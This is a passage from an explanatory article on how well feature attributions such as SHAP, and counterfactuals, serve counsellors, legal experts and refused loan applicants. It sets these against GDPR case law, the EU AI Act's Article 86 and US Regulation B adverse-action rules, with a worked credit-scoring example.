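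Even so, this is some of the most direct field evidence for Watson's argument that the effect of an attribution depends on what its reader already believes. SHAP could describe the model correctly and still leave a counsellor worse off. The list did not explain why the model associated a college education with a higher risk. Wan and colleagues suggest giving counsellors possible reasons for such associations, information about the model's training and feedback on their own mistakes, but they did not test whether any of this would have helped.

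Staff who screen child-welfare reports in Colorado wanted similar information. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes a tool with bar charts showing how each factor contributed to the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home. The screeners preferred this to an account of how the model worked. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the project's senior researcher, said such experts mainly want to know why a prediction differs from their own intuition. Explaining that difference requires comparing the prediction with what the screener expected, whereas the standard comparison is with the average case.

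Simpler models may not avoid the problem. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied a multinational fashion company and concluded that giving people interpretable algorithms may lead to worse decisions.

### What legal experts found missing

In the European Union, an explanation may also have to help someone challenge a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected usually has the right to contest it and have a human intervene.

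*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts whether common explanations would be good enough for this purpose. The researchers contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine completed questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. In the questionnaire, the experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations meant for an ordinary customer whose loan application a random forest had rejected.

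All nine saw a global SHAP plot, which averages attributions over many customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision:

- Eight saw local SHAP plots for the customer.
- Six saw DiCE, in the form of a table with two similar customers who received the other prediction.
- Four saw LORE, which gives one rule that accounts for the refusal and another that would lead to approval.

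The experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The global plot contained nothing about the customer's own case, and one expert suspected it would mislead people into thinking that moving money from savings to a current account would improve their chances. Some thought local SHAP would at least show a customer where to inquire further, but most considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

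DiCE helped the experts understand the decision better, and a small majority thought it would help a customer contest the refusal. It would also let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. But one expert could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The four people who saw LORE disagreed about it.

The experts missed the bank's justification most. They wanted plain text, alongside any plot, explaining why the bank considered a feature relevant and whether its use was lawful. Several preferred a general account of the model combined with details of the individual case. The experts' answers hardly changed when the model had wrongly classed the customer as high-risk.

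Nine experts can't establish what the GDPR requires, and State and colleagues don't claim they can. The experts were also guessing what ordinary customers would understand. The formats differed too, so the experts may have disliked the plots rather than the Shapley values. Still, a better plot would not provide the missing justification. An attribution of −24 for income describes how the model uses income, and the bank has to give the reason for using income.

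### What EU law requires

Lawyers have long argued over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Recital 71 mentions one, but recitals only help interpret the law and are not binding by themselves. Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the assessment, and the court responsible for enforcing that finding asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

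According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data were used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

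The release also covers counterfactuals, but in more cautious terms. It "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This wording presents counterfactuals as one suitable way of meeting the duty and does not require every company to produce them. Commentators sometimes go further than the release. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *ECJ on scoring* (2025), concludes that companies must provide detailed information on "the data and formulas", although the release contains no general duty to disclose formulas.

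The bank could tell the refused applicant that a high income with the same savings would have scored 90 and led to approval. The standard attributions of −24 and +11 would not provide this information. But the Court's suggestion leaves open which variations a company should describe. For example, an applicant with low income and low savings would have to raise both to get the loan. A bank that varied one feature at a time could truthfully report that raising either one alone would not have changed the decision.

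The word "result" is also ambiguous when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in its earlier SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The company that produces the score may not know the cutoff its client uses, so it might be able to say how the score would change but not whether the client would then accept the customer.

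Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes most credit scoring. The right applies even when a person makes the final decision. Someone who considers that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 does not specify a method of explanation or a comparison group.

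The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. An amending law then postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have changed. However, it depends on the high-risk category, and a lender could argue that applicants cannot use it until the rules for that category apply.

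### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law gives applicants a more specific right under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official interpretation suggests giving no more than four reasons. A lender may name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so a notice can satisfy the rule without telling the applicant what to change.

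In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal even when they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). In a second circular, it concluded that lenders could not choose reasons from its sample forms if those reasons did not accurately describe the refusal (CFPB, 2023).

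The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, argues in an article for lawyers that they can still use the 67 withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025), though a court need not agree.

The official interpretation of Regulation B also addresses whom to compare an applicant with, which the EU texts leave open. It describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons but requires neither. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark. The wording suits scorecards that award separate points for each factor. Shapley values can extend the idea to models with interactions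 between factors, but a lender would still have to show that its results were substantially similar to those of an accepted method.

The two comparisons can produce different notices. Suppose the bank lowers its approval mark to 50, and an applicant with low income and low savings is refused with a score of 20. If the applicant is compared with all past applicants, income gets −19 and savings get −14, so the notice could list both. The past applicants who scored exactly 50 had high income and low savings. If the applicant is compared with them, income gets −30 and savings get 0, so the notice would list only income.

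In this case the second notice is more useful, because a high income alone would secure the loan and high savings alone would not. The applicant could not tell from either notice which comparison the bank had used. When a lender estimates the attributions by sampling, a rerun might also change which reasons are listed.

### Three questions about the same model

A developer looking for errors, a regulator checking for bias and a refused applicant would each need different information from the bank.

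Suppose a programming error disconnects the income column, so that the model uses savings alone. With the marginal reference, income gets an attribution of zero for every applicant, which should alert the developer. The conditional reference would still give income some credit for its correlation with savings, and the developer might then assume that the column works. The marginal reference is therefore better for this check, although it would not reveal an error in an applicant's recorded income.

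A regulator may want to know whether the original model disadvantages women. Sex is not one of the model's inputs, so the marginal attribution for sex is always zero. Suppose the bank's past applicants divide as follows.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| low income, low savings | 25 | 15 |
| high income, low savings | 5 | 5 |
| low income, high savings | 5 | 5 |
| high income, high savings | 15 | 25 |
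| average score | 46 | 60 |
| approved | 30% | 50% |

The zero correctly indicates that the model does not use sex directly, but women still score 14 points lower on average and receive fewer loans. If the regulator adds sex as a third feature and uses the conditional reference, sex gets an attribution of about −2.9 for a woman with low income and high savings. That value reflects an association, but it is far smaller than the gap between the groups because income and savings receive most of the attribution. The regulator can measure the gap from the scores and decisions without any attribution. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on the law and on the bank's reasons for using income and savings.

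The refused applicant wants to know what separated them from the people who got loans. Comparing them with the 40 approved applicants gives −50 for income and 0 for savings, which answers that question better than −24 and +11. If the applicant also wants to know what would have led to approval, the bank can run the model on a changed application. The bank would still have to find out whether the applicant could earn more and whether the other facts in the application would stay the same.
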